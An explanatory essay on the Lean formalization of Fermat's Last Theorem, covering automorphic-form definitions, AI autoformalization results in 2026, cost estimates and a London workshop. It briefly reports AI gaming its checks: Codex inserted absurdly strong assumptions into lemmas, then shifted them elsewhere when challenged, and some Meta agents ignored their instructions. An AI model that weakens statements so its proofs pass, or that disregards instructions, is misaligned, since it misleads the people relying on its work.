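The project's work in 2025 centred on defining the automorphic forms used in the modularity lifting theorem, and on one theorem about them, which Buzzard proved with Mercuri, Jasper, Crim, Coram, Dillies and others. These are automorphic forms on a totally definite quaternion algebra D over a totally real field F.

The forms are functions on a much larger number system that contains D. To build it, one extends F to its finite adeles. If F is the rational numbers, a finite adele is a list with one p-adic number for each prime p, where a p-adic number, roughly speaking, records information modulo p, p², p³ and so on. All but finitely many entries in the list must be p-adic integers. Extending D in the same way gives a ring D_f. A level is a compact open subgroup U of the invertible elements of D_f, and a weight 2 form of level U is a function f on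 those invertible elements that satisfies

- f(dg) = f(g) for every nonzero d in D
- f(gu) = f(g) for every u in U.

The project's Lean definition adds the condition that multiplying g by an invertible finite adele of F does not change f(g) either.

The theorem states that for each level these forms make up a finite-dimensional space. The two conditions make f constant on each set D^× g U, where D^× means the nonzero elements of D. These sets divide up the invertible elements of D_f, so choosing a form means choosing one number for each set. The theorem is therefore equivalent to the claim that there are finitely many sets, which is why a form can be thought of as a finite list of numbers.

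Buzzard (2024), in *Final Formalizing Fermat lecture*, gave the plan for the proof. It uses the full adeles, which add real-number coordinates to the finite ones, and the corresponding extension D_A of D. One can measure volume in D_A, and multiplying by an invertible element scales all volumes by a fixed factor. Let G be the group of elements whose factor is 1, which includes all of D^×. The main step is to show that the quotient of G by D^× is compact:

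1. D sits inside D_A much as the whole numbers sit inside the real line, and the quotient of D_A by D has a finite volume m. Choose a compact set E whose volume is greater than m.
2. Take any β in G. The set βE has the same volume as E, so it is too big to fit into the quotient without overlapping itself. It must contain two different points, βe₁ and βe₂, whose difference lies in D. Every nonzero element of D is invertible, so β(e₁ − e₂) is in D^×.
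3. The same argument with β⁻¹, multiplying on the other side, gives e₃ and e₄ in E such that (e₃ − e₄)β⁻¹ is in D^×.
4. Multiply these two elements so that β cancels. The product (e₃ − e₄)(e₁ − e₂) is in D, and it is also in a compact set that does not depend on β. Only finitely many elements of D are in that set.
5. It follows that β is an element of D^× times an element of a fixed compact set, so the quotient is compact.

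Forgetting the real coordinates maps this quotient onto the quotient of the invertible elements of D_f by D^×, so the second quotient is also compact. The sets D^× g U correspond to disjoint open subsets that cover the second quotient, so there are only finitely many of them.

Buzzard described the last part of this argument as long and inelegant but not technical. He also joked about beating the analysts, because at the time Mathlib had no proof that the classical spaces of modular forms are finite-dimensional either.

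The project needs the result because the proof has to control the size of the ring T in the lifting theorem, and T consists of operators on this space, called Hecke operators. The result is old enough that Buzzard could have assumed it, but he wanted its key objects in Mathlib.

Proving the theorem also tested the definition. If someone had left out either condition on f, the space would have been infinite-dimensional and the proof would have failed. Some mistakes could still have gone unnoticed, though. If the definition had included an extra condition that forced f to be 0 everywhere, the space would have had dimension zero and the theorem would still have been true.

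According to a comment in the Lean code of *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, its definition of a weight 2 form is right only if the division algebra D satisfies an extra condition, which totally definite algebras over totally real fields satisfy. The code leaves the condition out because general definitions are preferred in Mathlib. The formal theorem therefore covers every division algebra that is finite-dimensional over a number field and has that field as its centre. It is true for all of them, but for some it is not about automorphic forms, and a reader still has to know the extra condition to tell which.

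The team also made its definition less general. An earlier version of the plan, from Imperial College London, allowed any weight and any "character", a rule for how f changes when one multiplies by adeles of F. According to that version, the proof of the lifting theorem needs certain nontrivial characters. The later blueprint fixes weight 2 and the trivial character, saying that Fermat's Last Theorem needs nothing more and that these restrictions would be easy to remove. Both versions allow forms with values modulo pⁿ as well as complex values. The project needs the forms modulo pⁿ, which require complicated algebraic geometry in the classical theory.

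By April 2026 the team was writing a paper about the finished proof and moving its key parts into Mathlib. It had already been submitting some supporting material in December 2024, such as the product formula, the fact that the sizes of a nonzero rational number at all the primes and in the real numbers multiply to 1. Getting code into Mathlib takes time. In *Accelerating mathematics* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard counted more than 2,000 contributions waiting for human reviewers, though he thought the Mathlib Initiative, which pays experts to review, had sped up the process considerably.

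### The summer school on class field theory

In July 2025 Buzzard and Richard Hill lectured at a summer school in Oxford that aimed to start formalizing class field theory. This theory describes the extensions of a number field whose symmetries commute, and the Langlands program tries to generalize it. According to the report on the Lean community's *Formalizing Class Field Theory* week, each day had two 75-minute lectures in the morning and about four hours of group work in the afternoon, often with number theorists and Lean experts on the same team. Hill had prepared a blueprint and skeleton code full of `sorry`s for the teams to replace.

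During the week, several teams found that they needed the same missing definition, that of a nonarchimedean local field, which is a number system such as the p-adic numbers. Textbooks characterize these fields in several equivalent ways, and the participants had to choose one that worked well in Lean. One group paused its project on Lubin–Tate theory, a way of constructing extensions of local fields, because the basic facts about the fields had to come first. Mohit Hulse, who was new to Lean, switched to working on the definition and joined Anand Rao Tadipatri in proving that every extension of one local field by another is finite. As they wrote the proof in Lean, they kept finding subtleties that required new arguments, which had subtleties of their own. A year later, the formalization of local class field theory, the PhD project of Buzzard's student Edison Xie, was nearly finished.

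### Why Buzzard thought definitions would hold AI back

Very few people know both the mathematics and Lean well enough to do this work. Buzzard wrote in *Accelerating mathematics* that he had been training PhD students and postdocs in both, but that technology companies kept hiring them. Experts in the Langlands program would usually rather prove new theorems, which helps their careers more than formalizing basic material in Lean.

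In February 2026, Buzzard (2026) suggested in *sloplib*, on the Lean forum, that AI could instead develop some of the elliptic curve theory he needed, though the code would be poorly written and the proofs perhaps ten times too long. The discussion soon turned to the difficulty of some definitions, and Asher (2026) opened a separate thread, *AI Lean definitions*, on how well AI can write them. An ugly proof is tolerable because the kernel has checked it. But Buzzard noted in his blog post that code still compiles when an AI system gets one condition in a definition wrong.

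Buzzard's example was the definition of a reductive group, a kind of matrix group needed to define automorphic representations in general. Asked what would convince him that an AI-written definition was correct, he suggested using it to formally prove the theorem that classifies these groups over an algebraically closed field. This is a good test because a wrong definition would be very unlikely to give the right classification. But the proof would itself be a very long project, and Buzzard thought that AI alone could not do it. The other option was for an expert to read the definition.

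In his Exeter talk in April, Buzzard applied this to Fermat's Last Theorem. AI systems had recently formalized some impressive results, including a proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions, but he argued that their developers had carefully chosen targets whose definitions were all already in Mathlib or easy to write. The Leech lattice from the sphere-packing proof, for instance, is the set of all whole-number combinations of 24 explicit vectors. He didn't mean this purely as a criticism of AI companies, because people's early successes, such as the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, were also long proofs about elementary objects.

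The full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is different. Buzzard listed some of the definitions it needs:

- automorphic forms for GL₂, the group of invertible 2 × 2 matrices, and for its close relatives
- Shimura varieties and their canonical models, which are versions of these spaces defined over number fields
- L² cohomology, which studies the shape of a space using functions and forms whose squares have finite integrals
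- the complex manifold that corresponds to a smooth algebraic variety over the complex numbers.

None of these was in Mathlib, and he thought adding any of them would need careful planning. Mathlib did not even have the moduli space of elliptic curves, whose points correspond to the curves. Buzzard had called this gap "a big hole" for the project in December 2025. He was not going to set aside his other work to write the four definitions himself, because their main use is to prove theorems that the reduction can assume, and the reduction needed plenty of other subtle definitions.

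One of these was the definition of Hilbert modular forms, which generalize modular forms from the rational numbers to totally real fields. Buzzard used it to test how well AI could write definitions. The first attempt was wrong, and after he complained, the second was less wrong. The third was nearly right, but by then he thought it would have been easier to write the definition himself. This was a single informal test of a model he did not name in his slides, but it shows that the AI needed someone who could recognize a wrong definition of a Hilbert modular form, and few people can. The mathematician Bin Dong asked him whether that role could also be automated, for example with a set of instructions for Claude. Buzzard thought it was an interesting question.

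He made a similar case at a symposium at Stanford that spring. The Stanford Daily reports that Leo de Moura, who co-founded Lean, agreed that people would still have to check whether statements and definitions capture a paper's intended meaning.

### The two challenges and the 2029 forecast

Buzzard ended the Exeter talk with two challenges for anyone who thought AI would soon formalize the whole proof.

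The first challenge was to autoformalize Mazur's theorem, which the project assumes. Mathlib has the definitions needed to state the theorem, but the proof also needs integral models of modular curves, which are versions of the curves that make sense modulo primes. Buzzard called them a "baby special case" of what the theory of Shimura varieties requires. The challenge suits a machine because people would not have to trust the new definitions. If the kernel accepted the proof, the theorem would be true however the AI had defined a modular curve. Anthropic's complete proof in August partly met this challenge because, according to Xena, it contains enough of Mazur's work to deal with Frey curves.

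The second was to define the moduli spaces of PEL abelian varieties. An abelian variety is a higher-dimensional version of an elliptic curve, and PEL stands for three extra structures on it: a polarization, endomorphisms and a level structure. Buzzard wanted these spaces as algebraic varieties over a number field, each with its universal abelian variety, a single family containing all the abelian varieties the space describes. The result here is a definition, so successful compilation would show much less than it would for a proof. He did not expect an easy solution, and he pointed out that any proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would then have to establish hard theorems about these spaces.

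Buzzard saw no path to the full proof by 2029 because AI could not yet write the complex definitions that were missing. He expected this to change but did not know when. Meta had just formalized a 700-page textbook in a week, and the full proof is only about three or four times as long. Buzzard joked that he could spend the grant on a round-the-world cruise, return in 2028, formalize everything in a week with the tools of the day and deliver far more than he had promised. But he did not take the textbook as evidence that AI could soon formalize the proof, because the textbook's definitions took only a line or two of Lean each.

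The forecast held for four months. A full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does not require anyone to trust AI-written definitions unread, though Buzzard was right that nobody should. If an AI system writes a bad definition and the next proof fails, it can try again. The theorem's final statement is about whole numbers, so it does not depend on those definitions.

Buzzard also posed a problem that used theorems to check a definition. It concerns compact Riemann surfaces, which are closed surfaces with a complex structure. Each has a Jacobian, a group that is also a complex manifold, whose dimension is the surface's genus, or number of holes. *Jacobian of a compact Riemann surface (Buzzard challenge)* contains 24 `sorry`s to fill, some of them definitions and the rest properties that the definitions must satisfy. These properties prevent a solver from defining every Jacobian as a single point,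 because every genus would then be 0, and one of the required theorems states that the genus is 0 only if the surface is topologically a sphere. Merten's algebraic version, *Jacobian of a smooth proper curve (Merten challenge)*, is stricter because it requires a universal property, which determines the Jacobian up to isomorphism. A user called rkirov solved Buzzard's version on 11 June 2026, two months after the Exeter talk, with three Claude models and some open-source contributions.

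## Deciding how much of the work to give to AI

When Buzzard planned the rest of his project in April 2026, he had to guess how much of it AI could take over. His Exeter slides list three results from March as evidence. The groups behind them give somewhat different figures from his and explain how they chose their problems, which matters a great deal for Fermat's Last Theorem.

### The results from early 2026

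The sphere packing problem is to find how densely equal balls can fill a space. Maryna Viazovska solved it in dimension 8 in 2016 and soon afterwards, with four colleagues, in dimension 24. In March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalize the 8-dimensional proof. Their team wrote a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean. Then Gauss, an AI system from the start-up Math, Inc., finished the formal proof in five days and brought the code to 80,000 lines, as Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*. The team had expected to need six more months, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026).

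Buzzard's slides feature the 24-dimensional case, which is better evidence of what AI could do alone because Gauss had no blueprint for it. Gauss started from the published paper and searched the literature when it needed more, though it could presumably reuse the theory of modular forms from dimension 8. It wrote around 120,000 lines, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*. The 200,000 lines in Buzzard's slides are the total for both dimensions, including what people wrote. Buzzard says the work took one week, as does Lichtman (2026) in *Scaling up autoformalization*, the abstract of a talk about Gauss, but Math, Inc.'s announcement gives two weeks. The company did not disclose the cost.

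The second result came from a group in Beijing, whose system Archon formalized OpenAI's solutions to two of the ten research-level problems in First Proof. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, report about 50 hours and $1,200 for Problem 4, and 30 hours and $750 for Problem 6. Buzzard rounds the total to four days and $2,000, for 12,000 lines of code. A mathematician spent about twenty minutes a day reading Archon's progress reports and gave it one single-sentence hint, at a point in Problem 4 where Mathlib lacked some of the analysis it needed.

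Archon sometimes got around such gaps by itself. The usual proof of one step in Problem 4 applies the residue theorem, which needs a theory of contour integrals that Mathlib lacked. Archon instead derived the step from a classical formula of Euler and Jacobi, using only algebra. In another project, on an open problem in commutative algebra, its first approach relied on a countability assumption that does not follow from the usual axioms of mathematics. Archon found this flaw and rebuilt that part of the proof without human help.

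The third result was the textbook, an introduction to algebraic combinatorics by Darij Grinberg. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta marked 340 of the book's definitions and theorems as targets and had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 work on a shared code base. Some agents wrote statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs, some filled in the proofs, and others reviewed each change before it went in. After a week they had covered all 340 targets in 130,000 lines. The book has just over 500 pages and the team ran about 30,000 agents, not the 700 pages and 13,000 agents in Buzzard's slides. Fewer than 3,500 of the agents produced work that went into the code base.

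The agents had the most trouble with a map called the Bender–Knuth involution, which the book takes five pages to define. They wrote two definitions of it, both wrong. Other agents then proved the lemmas that happened to be true for the wrong definitions. Where a lemma was false, they left a counterexample and a comment but did not repair the definition. The researchers paused the run a few times and launched separate agents to find out what was blocking progress.

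The groups' own accounts support Buzzard's point that they had picked material suited to Mathlib. The Meta team wanted a book with complete proofs and few outside references, on a subject that could be built directly on Mathlib. Ju and colleagues skipped five of the ten First Proof problems because Mathlib lacked too much of the background, and another three because the difficulty lay in finding the right construction. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that Lean still lacked the building blocks for many areas, so the company could not yet formalize proofs in those areas. The March results therefore gave Buzzard good reason to expect AI to help with long proofs, but little reason to expect it to build the missing theory behind Fermat's Last Theorem.

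### The unit distance conjecture

A stronger test came from a problem in plane geometry. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly 1 apart is never more than n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs.

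Erdős's own examples came from the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole numbers. The new proof uses larger number systems with more symmetry, as OpenAI explains in its announcement. The final calculation is short. According to the proof sketch in Lean's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, a benchmark page for AI systems, a number field of size f yields a set of n points such that

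- n is at most e^(Bf)
- the number of pairs is at least ½ · n · e^(γf/2).

Here B and γ are positive constants, the same for every field in an infinite sequence. The first line implies that e^f is at least n^(1/B), so the number of pairs is at least ½ · n^(1 + γ/(2B)). For large n this is more than n^(1 + γ/(4B)), which gives δ = γ/(4B).

The proof needs infinitely many fields that share the same constants, which are hard to find because larger fields normally have more ramification, and this changes the constants. A class field tower avoids the problem because each field in it is an unramified extension of the one before. Many towers stop after a few steps, but Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that infinite ones exist.

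In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard writes that he got an email on 26 May from Michael Freedman, a Fields medallist and the chief science officer of the AI company Logical Intelligence. The company's system, Aleph Prover, had formalized all of OpenAI's paper except the deep number theory, which it assumed.

Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) gives the details. The proof has 33,087 lines. Aleph Prover began with around 30 assumed theorems and reduced them to two. Both concern the group G of symmetries of the largest unramified extension that one can build from a number field F in steps of degree p, where p is an odd prime. Let d be the smallest number of elements that generate G, and let r be the number of relations needed to describe it. The assumed theorems are:

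- If G is finite and has more than one element, then d² < 4r (Golod and Shafarevich, 1964).
- r ≤ d + c, where c is a number that one can read off from F and p (Shafarevich, 1963).

Together the two theorems show that G is infinite whenever d is large enough. For example, take p = 3 and let F be the rational numbers extended by the square root of a positive whole number. Then c = 1. If G needs five generators, the second theorem gives r ≤ 6, so 4r is at most 24. But d² is 25, so the first theorem rules out a finite G. The extension is therefore infinite, and the tower never stops.

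Assuming results that a paper only cites was normal practice. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami et al., 2026) describes a system that does so on purpose, because referees do not recheck every reference either. For five of the seven research papers it was run on, the finished proof assumed well-known theorems. Buzzard's plan to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s likewise assumes those results. In May, an AI system took about a week to do a small version of the job he had promised his funder, assuming only two theorems, both from the 1960s.

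The job still needed people like Buzzard. He read the assumed theorems in Aleph Prover's first version and found some of the statements were wrong, which the kernel could not have detected. The company's second run corrected them.

### Removing the assumption

On 26 June Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced a formal proof of the same result that assumed only the axioms of mathematics. He had steered a new OpenAI model called Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean, more than half the size of Mathlib, in three weeks. Alexeev published the code in *Erdos90*, and Buzzard ran it in a sandbox on his own machine because Lean code can contain harmful commands.

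The theorem that Logical Intelligence had left out takes more than 100 pages to prove and needs large parts of global class field theory. The global theory deals with number fields, whereas Edison Xie's PhD project covers only the local theory. Buzzard writes that in 2025 formalizing the global theory "seemed like a fantasy". He described Sol's code as sometimes horrible and sometimes decent, but it contained proofs of really hard theorems in that theory. He thinks this may have been when he accepted that large AI-written developments of mathematics were inevitable.

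He had good reasons to weigh this more heavily than the March results. Sol worked on the number theory because OpenAI's proof depended on it, not because anyone had chosen it to suit Lean, and Sol had to supply whatever Mathlib lacked. The mathematics was also relevant to the project, because the Taylor–Wiles method uses the cohomology of number fields to count the generators of the ring R, and Sol had proved substantial theorems about that cohomology.

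*The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* formalizes L. Alpöge's one-page proof of a weaker version of the unit distance result, which still contradicts Erdős's conjecture but does not achieve a fixed δ. Alpöge replaced the class field tower with explicit fields, obtained by adjoining square roots to the rational numbers. Three AI systems, directed from a single Claude session, finished the formal proof in one working day, 11 June, with the help of existing Lean libraries. The two efforts used different systems and were run by different people, so their times are only roughly comparable, but most of Sol's three weeks probably went into class field theory.

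Sol's result left some questions open. Its final theorem is about points in the plane, so nobody had to trust its definitions in number theory, and it did not show that AI could write definitions fit for Mathlib. Neither the repository's description nor Buzzard's account gives the cost or explains how much steering Alexeev did. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics, argue that reports on such projects should disclose both. The record up to the end of June is patchy on cost in particular:

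| Project | Starting material | AI output | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | Blueprint and 20,000 lines of Lean | 60,000 more lines | 5 days | Undisclosed |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 | Research paper | About 120,000 lines | 1 or 2 weeks | Undisclosed |
| First Proof, Problems 4 and 6 | AI-written proofs | 12,000 lines | 80 hours | $1,950 |
| Combinatorics textbook | 500 pages with full proofs | 130,000 lines | 1 week | About $100,000 |
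| Unit distance, two theorems assumed | AI-written paper | 33,087 lines | About a week | Undisclosed |
| Unit distance, complete | AI-written paper | 1.2 million lines | 3 weeks | Undisclosed |

### What the full proof might cost

Only the textbook has both a price and a page count. It cost $100,000 for 500 pages, or $200 a page. Buzzard also gives $200 a page in his slides, although his figure of 700 pages would make it $143. The full Fermat proof, at 2,000 to 3,000 pages, would cost $400,000 to $600,000 at $200 a page and could cost as little as $290,000 at $143. His £1 million grant would cover the cost at either rate.

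Even the $100,000 is uncertain. The Meta team's logs do not record how often the model could reuse text it had already processed, which costs much less than processing it again. Without any reuse, formalizing the textbook would have cost $430,000. On the other hand, the run was wasteful. About half the input went to agents that the team never resumed after technical failures, and some agents ignored their instructions and tried to prove theorems that the book only cites. Gloeckle and colleagues think the same models could do the job for between a third and a tenth of the price, which would bring the Fermat estimate down to between $40,000 and $200,000.

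A bigger problem is that the calculation treats all pages as equally hard. The textbook took about 260 lines of Lean per page. The sphere packing papers, which Gloeckle and colleagues put at 40 pages, became 200,000 lines, or 5,000 per page. A textbook for graduate students spells out its arguments, whereas a research paper leaves out steps that experts can supply and cites other papers for the rest. Much of the Fermat proof exists only in research papers.

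If every page of the proof took 5,000 lines, formalizing all of it would cost $8 million to $12 million at the textbook's rate of about 77 cents a line, or $1.6 million to $2.4 million at the First Proof problems' rate of 16 cents. These figures are probably too high, because Buzzard's page count already includes the background that made the sphere packing code so long, and some of that background is in textbooks. But the plausible range runs from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. An AI company could afford any amount in that range, though Buzzard could be sure of affording only the lower part.

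Until June, a more basic objection to pricing the proof by the page was that no AI system had built a large missing theory of this kind, so nobody knew whether spending more money would produce one. Sol's proof made it reasonable to ask what the work would cost.

### The case for waiting until 2028

Buzzard joked about going on a cruise and letting the tools of 2028 do the work. The idea deserves serious consideration because the tools were improving very quickly. Math, Inc. lists its largest projects as 3,500 lines in June 2025, 25,000 in September and about 200,000 in February 2026. By June, Sol had written six times as much. Line counts overstate AI's progress because AI tends to write long-winded code. Math, Inc.'s sphere packing code, for example, had reached 500,000 lines before Gauss shortened it. Still, anyone who spent 2026 formalizing a long proof by hand took the risk that a machine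 would soon do it in days.

This had just happened to Hariharan. His team had worked on dimension 8 for two years and had set aside part of it for a student's undergraduate thesis when Math, Inc. told them that Gauss had finished. Waiting also saves maintenance, because code written now may break when Lean or Mathlib changes.

The usual argument against waiting is that AI depends on what people have already built. In dimension 8, Gauss used the team's definitions and blueprint, and the March projects all relied on Mathlib. If everyone had decided in 2017 to wait for AI, there would have been no Mathlib for it to use. The argument was strong in April but weaker by the end of June, after Sol had filled such a large gap itself.

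A better reason for Buzzard not to wait for AI was that nobody had fully written down the proof he wanted. An autoformalization system needs a text to translate, and he was still writing out the modern route. Someone who simply waited for AI to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem was likely to get the 1995 proof, as happened in August.

A finished proof would also have met only some of Buzzard's aims. Hariharan and colleagues quote the logician Jeremy Avigad, who points out that nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem. The people formalizing it wanted to understand it better and build libraries for later work, and the more direct route taken by the AI system Gauss did not fully serve those aims. Buzzard had likewise promised definitions for Mathlib and a document that readers could explore. He would also need people who could read what the machines wrote, as he had done for Logical Intelligence. People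 learn to do that partly by formalizing mathematics themselves.

Buzzard was already postponing some of the work, though, and lost nothing by waiting. If AI proved Mazur's theorem and the other assumed results in 2028, he would have spent none of the grant on them. But he could not sensibly postpone writing out the modern route and settling its main definitions.

That left a large amount of technical background that the reduction needs and that mathematicians wrote up long ago, such as the theory of finite flat group schemes. Buzzard wanted this theory in Lean, and after June he had reason to think that AI could formalize it. He decided to try this at the workshop in London in July.

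## The London workshop of July 2026 and the size of the speed-up

The workshop ran from 6 to 10 July 2026 and brought 25 experts from several countries to London to work on the Fermat project. Buzzard organized it, and the start-up Logos Research paid for it. The company had proposed an experiment in which AI would try to formalize the prerequisites Buzzard needed, and perhaps the main ideas of the proof.

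The proposal came at a good time. Buzzard had just finished his 11-lecture course on the modern route and put the notes online next to the project's code, so an AI system had a text to translate. Ten days before the workshop, Alexeev had announced Sol's proof, which suggested that such a system could also supply background that Mathlib lacked.

A year earlier, Buzzard had run the Oxford summer school, a similar week without AI, where missing basics held up several teams. In London, participants could ask an AI system for such basics.

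### Logos Research and its tool

Logos Research is a spinout from Imperial College London. Its chief executive, Cristopher Salvi, is an associate professor in Buzzard's department, and his co-founder, Robert Smith, used to run automated trading and data science at Citi. They are aiming first at banks and hedge funds, which can lose a lot of money through a logical error in AI-written trading code. Silverman, in *Logos Research plans to make AI reasoning trustworthy in high-stakes environments*, names Khosla Ventures, XTX Ventures and SOSV as investors and Buzzard as an advisor. Buzzard is therefore not a neutral judge of the tool, although it was OpenAI's Sol that had changed his mind about AI in June.

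Logos builds LogosLib, a library of mathematics in Lean, and AI agents that work with it. An agent directs a language model, which uses the library to write code. A verification layer checks the code, and if the check finds a fault, the model tries again. Logos does not train its own language model, so customers connect the one they already use. In Bronson's *Is New Math the Answer to AI Slop Code?*, an interview by a partner at SOSV, Salvi described LogosLib as a graph database of mathematics with an interface that AI systems can search efficiently. He contrasted it with Mathlib, a collection of files that people wrote for other people.

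LogosLib accepts code written by humans and AI with very little filtering, and the company relies on its own software to keep the library stable. This is close to the "sloplib" that Buzzard had imagined on the Lean forum in February, a copy of Mathlib that AI would maintain and keep extending with correct but badly written proofs. He asked other users how such a library would collapse, if it did. Bryan Wang replied that the cause would probably be commercial, because AI companies might not want to cooperate and each could end up with a private copy.

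None of this showed that the tool could do number theory. Salvi told Bronson that Logos was concentrating on probability, differential equations and numerical analysis, which he thought Mathlib neglected. He cited a result on Verina, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks that require a formal proof that a program is correct. He reported 188 successes and attributed the other failure to the benchmark's checker, which lacked a lemma that the proof had taken from LogosLib. Buzzard, who tested the tool on a subject that has little to do with trading algorithms, wrote after the workshop that he had not been sure how good it would be.

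### What finite flat group schemes do in the proof

A group scheme is a system of polynomial equations whose solutions form a group in any number system. The equation xᵖ = 1 is an example, because the product of two solutions is another solution. It has p solutions in the complex numbers but only one modulo p, because there xᵖ − 1 is the same polynomial as (x − 1)ᵖ. The p solutions have merged into a single solution of multiplicity p at x = 1, just as the two roots of a quadratic can merge into a double root.

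For a finite group scheme, "flat" means that this count stays the same modulo every prime. For example, the system of equations x² = x and px = 0 is not flat. Its only rational solution is 0, but modulo p both 0 and 1 are solutions, so the count rises from one to two.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs finite flat group schemes because the p-torsion points of an elliptic curve merge modulo p. The curve has p² such points with algebraic coordinates, but at most p modulo p if it is still elliptic there. Reducing the points modulo p therefore loses information about the Galois representation, whereas a finite flat group scheme records their multiplicities. For the Frey curve, such a group scheme exists even when p divides abc and the curve degenerates modulo p, because p appears in the minimal discriminant to a power divisible by p. The same condition at the other odd primes removes ramification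 there.

Group schemes appear throughout the modern route. Hardly ramified representations must be flat at p, as must the representations in the modularity lifting theorem, so flatness has to be defined in Lean before anyone can properly state either the definition of "hardly ramified" or the theorem. Constructing the ring R of lifts in the theorem's proof also requires knowing that subrepresentations, quotients and direct sums of flat representations are flat. Michel Raynaud proved in 1974 that, for odd p and a base field in which p does not ramify, the representation determines the group scheme, which makes all of this much easier.

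The classification at 3 also depends on group schemes, because Fontaine's estimate concerns the field generated by the points of a finite flat group scheme. If p copies of every point add up to zero, p contributes less than p^(1 + 1/(p − 1)) to the measure of ramification. For p = 3 this bound is the 3^(3/2) in Buzzard's calculation.

Mathematicians knew the main theorems by the 1980s, so the project could have assumed them, but it could not assume the definitions. A definition is not much use without proofs of its basic properties.

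### The group scheme job

Buzzard uploaded some classic papers to two AI systems, Fable and ChatGPT, and had them jointly write an exposition of the theory in ordinary mathematical language. He read it through and, the day before the workshop, gave Logos the PDF instead of the original literature.

On the first day, the Logos team told him that one of the claims in the document was false and that they had an explicit counterexample. Buzzard looked and found that the document described a standard construction incorrectly. The theory itself was fine, so he called it a false alarm in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* and corrected the PDF. (By contrast, the counterexample that Sol found the day after the workshop, to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's about group schemes, was real.)

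The mistake shows a risk of using language models to prepare a text for autoformalization. A textbook with complete proofs, like the one Meta chose in March, is easier to formalize than a set of research papers, and Buzzard had language models write a text of that kind. This way nobody has to wait for an expert to write a book, but no referee has read the new text, and it can contain mistakes that were not in the papers.

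An expert's read-through is not enough to catch these mistakes either. Buzzard knows this subject well and still missed this one. His familiarity may even have made it easier to miss, because someone who has seen a standard construction many times tends to read the correct version into a wrong description. A system that has to turn every sentence into code cannot skim in this way.

Buzzard was struck that the complaint came as a counterexample. A human reader might have said that the argument was hard to follow, leaving the author unsure whether the argument or the reader was at fault. The counterexample showed that the claim was false as written, so nobody had to spend the week trying to prove it.

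AI systems do not always respond to a false or difficult claim so helpfully. In the sloplib discussion, Shreyas Srinivas described an attempt to formalize a famous theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson with OpenAI's Codex. The theorem says roughly that computers on a network with unpredictable delays cannot be guaranteed to reach agreement if even one of them may fail. The definitions went well, but when the proofs became difficult, Codex added absurdly strong assumptions to some of the lemmas. When Srinivas objected, it moved the assumptions to other lemmas or changed the definitions. He gave up after less than three hours. This was one late-night experiment with an older model, and Buzzard asked how he knew that a better AI would not have fixed the problem. But if the Logos system had behaved the same way, it could have added an assumption that hid the mistake in Buzzard's document.

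A formal counterexample still needs someone to interpret it. It proves that the statement in Lean is false, and the fault may lie in the translation. Everybody knows that a − b + b = a, for instance, but Lean accepts this proof that it is false:

```lean
theorem claim_is_false : ¬ ∀ a b : Nat, a - b + b = a :=
  fun h => absurd (h 0 1) (by decide)
```

The proof takes a to be 0 and b to be 1. Lean's natural numbers do not include −1, so Lean sets 0 − 1 to 0, and adding 1 gives 1 instead of 0. Here the original claim is right, and the translator should have used a type that includes negative numbers. At the workshop, the mistake was in the original claim rather than the translation. Buzzard could tell because he knew what the construction was supposed to be.

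The same check would miss a mistake that left every later claim true. For example, if the exposition had defined a class of group schemes too narrowly, all its theorems might still have held for the narrower class. Lean would then have accepted them, and the mistake would have appeared only when someone tried to apply them to the Frey curve. So the person who prepares the text should check its definitions most carefully and can rely more on the formalizer to find false lemmas. This is practical because definitions usually take up much less of a text than proofs.

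### The doubling

72news.ru reports that participants doubled the project's finished code in one day of joint work, bringing it to more than 40,000 lines. They therefore added around 20,000 lines that day.

On 1 May 2025 Buzzard said he had been working on the project officially for six months and unofficially for around a year. By the time of the workshop, it had averaged 31 lines a day since the official start in October 2024, or about 25 a day since the spring of 2024. If lines measure productivity, the day the code doubled was between 640 and 800 times as productive as an average day. The project also gained as much code that day as Mathlib gains in four weeks.

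The rate was not unusual for AI in 2026, however:

| Code | Lines | Time | Lines a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat project before the doubling | 20,000 | 21 months | 31 |
| Mathlib, to April 2026 | 2.25 million | 8.5 years | 725 |
| Combinatorics textbook, by Claude | 130,000 | 1 week | 19,000 |
| Fermat project, day of the doubling | 20,000 | 1 day | 20,000 |
| Unit distance proof, by Sol | 1.2 million | 3 weeks | 57,000 |
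| Complete Fermat proof, by Claude | 13 million | 11 days | 1.2 million |

The participants worked at about the speed of Meta's agents in March and a third of the speed of Sol in June. In April Buzzard had argued that AI developers were choosing targets that suited Mathlib. The workshop is interesting because AI produced code at a similar rate for his project, which was not such a target.

The ratio of 640 to 800 overstates what AI contributed, for three reasons. It compares a remarkable day with an average that includes weekends and holidays. It also counts code on the day someone added it to the repository, which may not be the day it was written. Finally, the earlier average leaves out some of the work people had done, because code that moves into Mathlib can leave the project's own repository.

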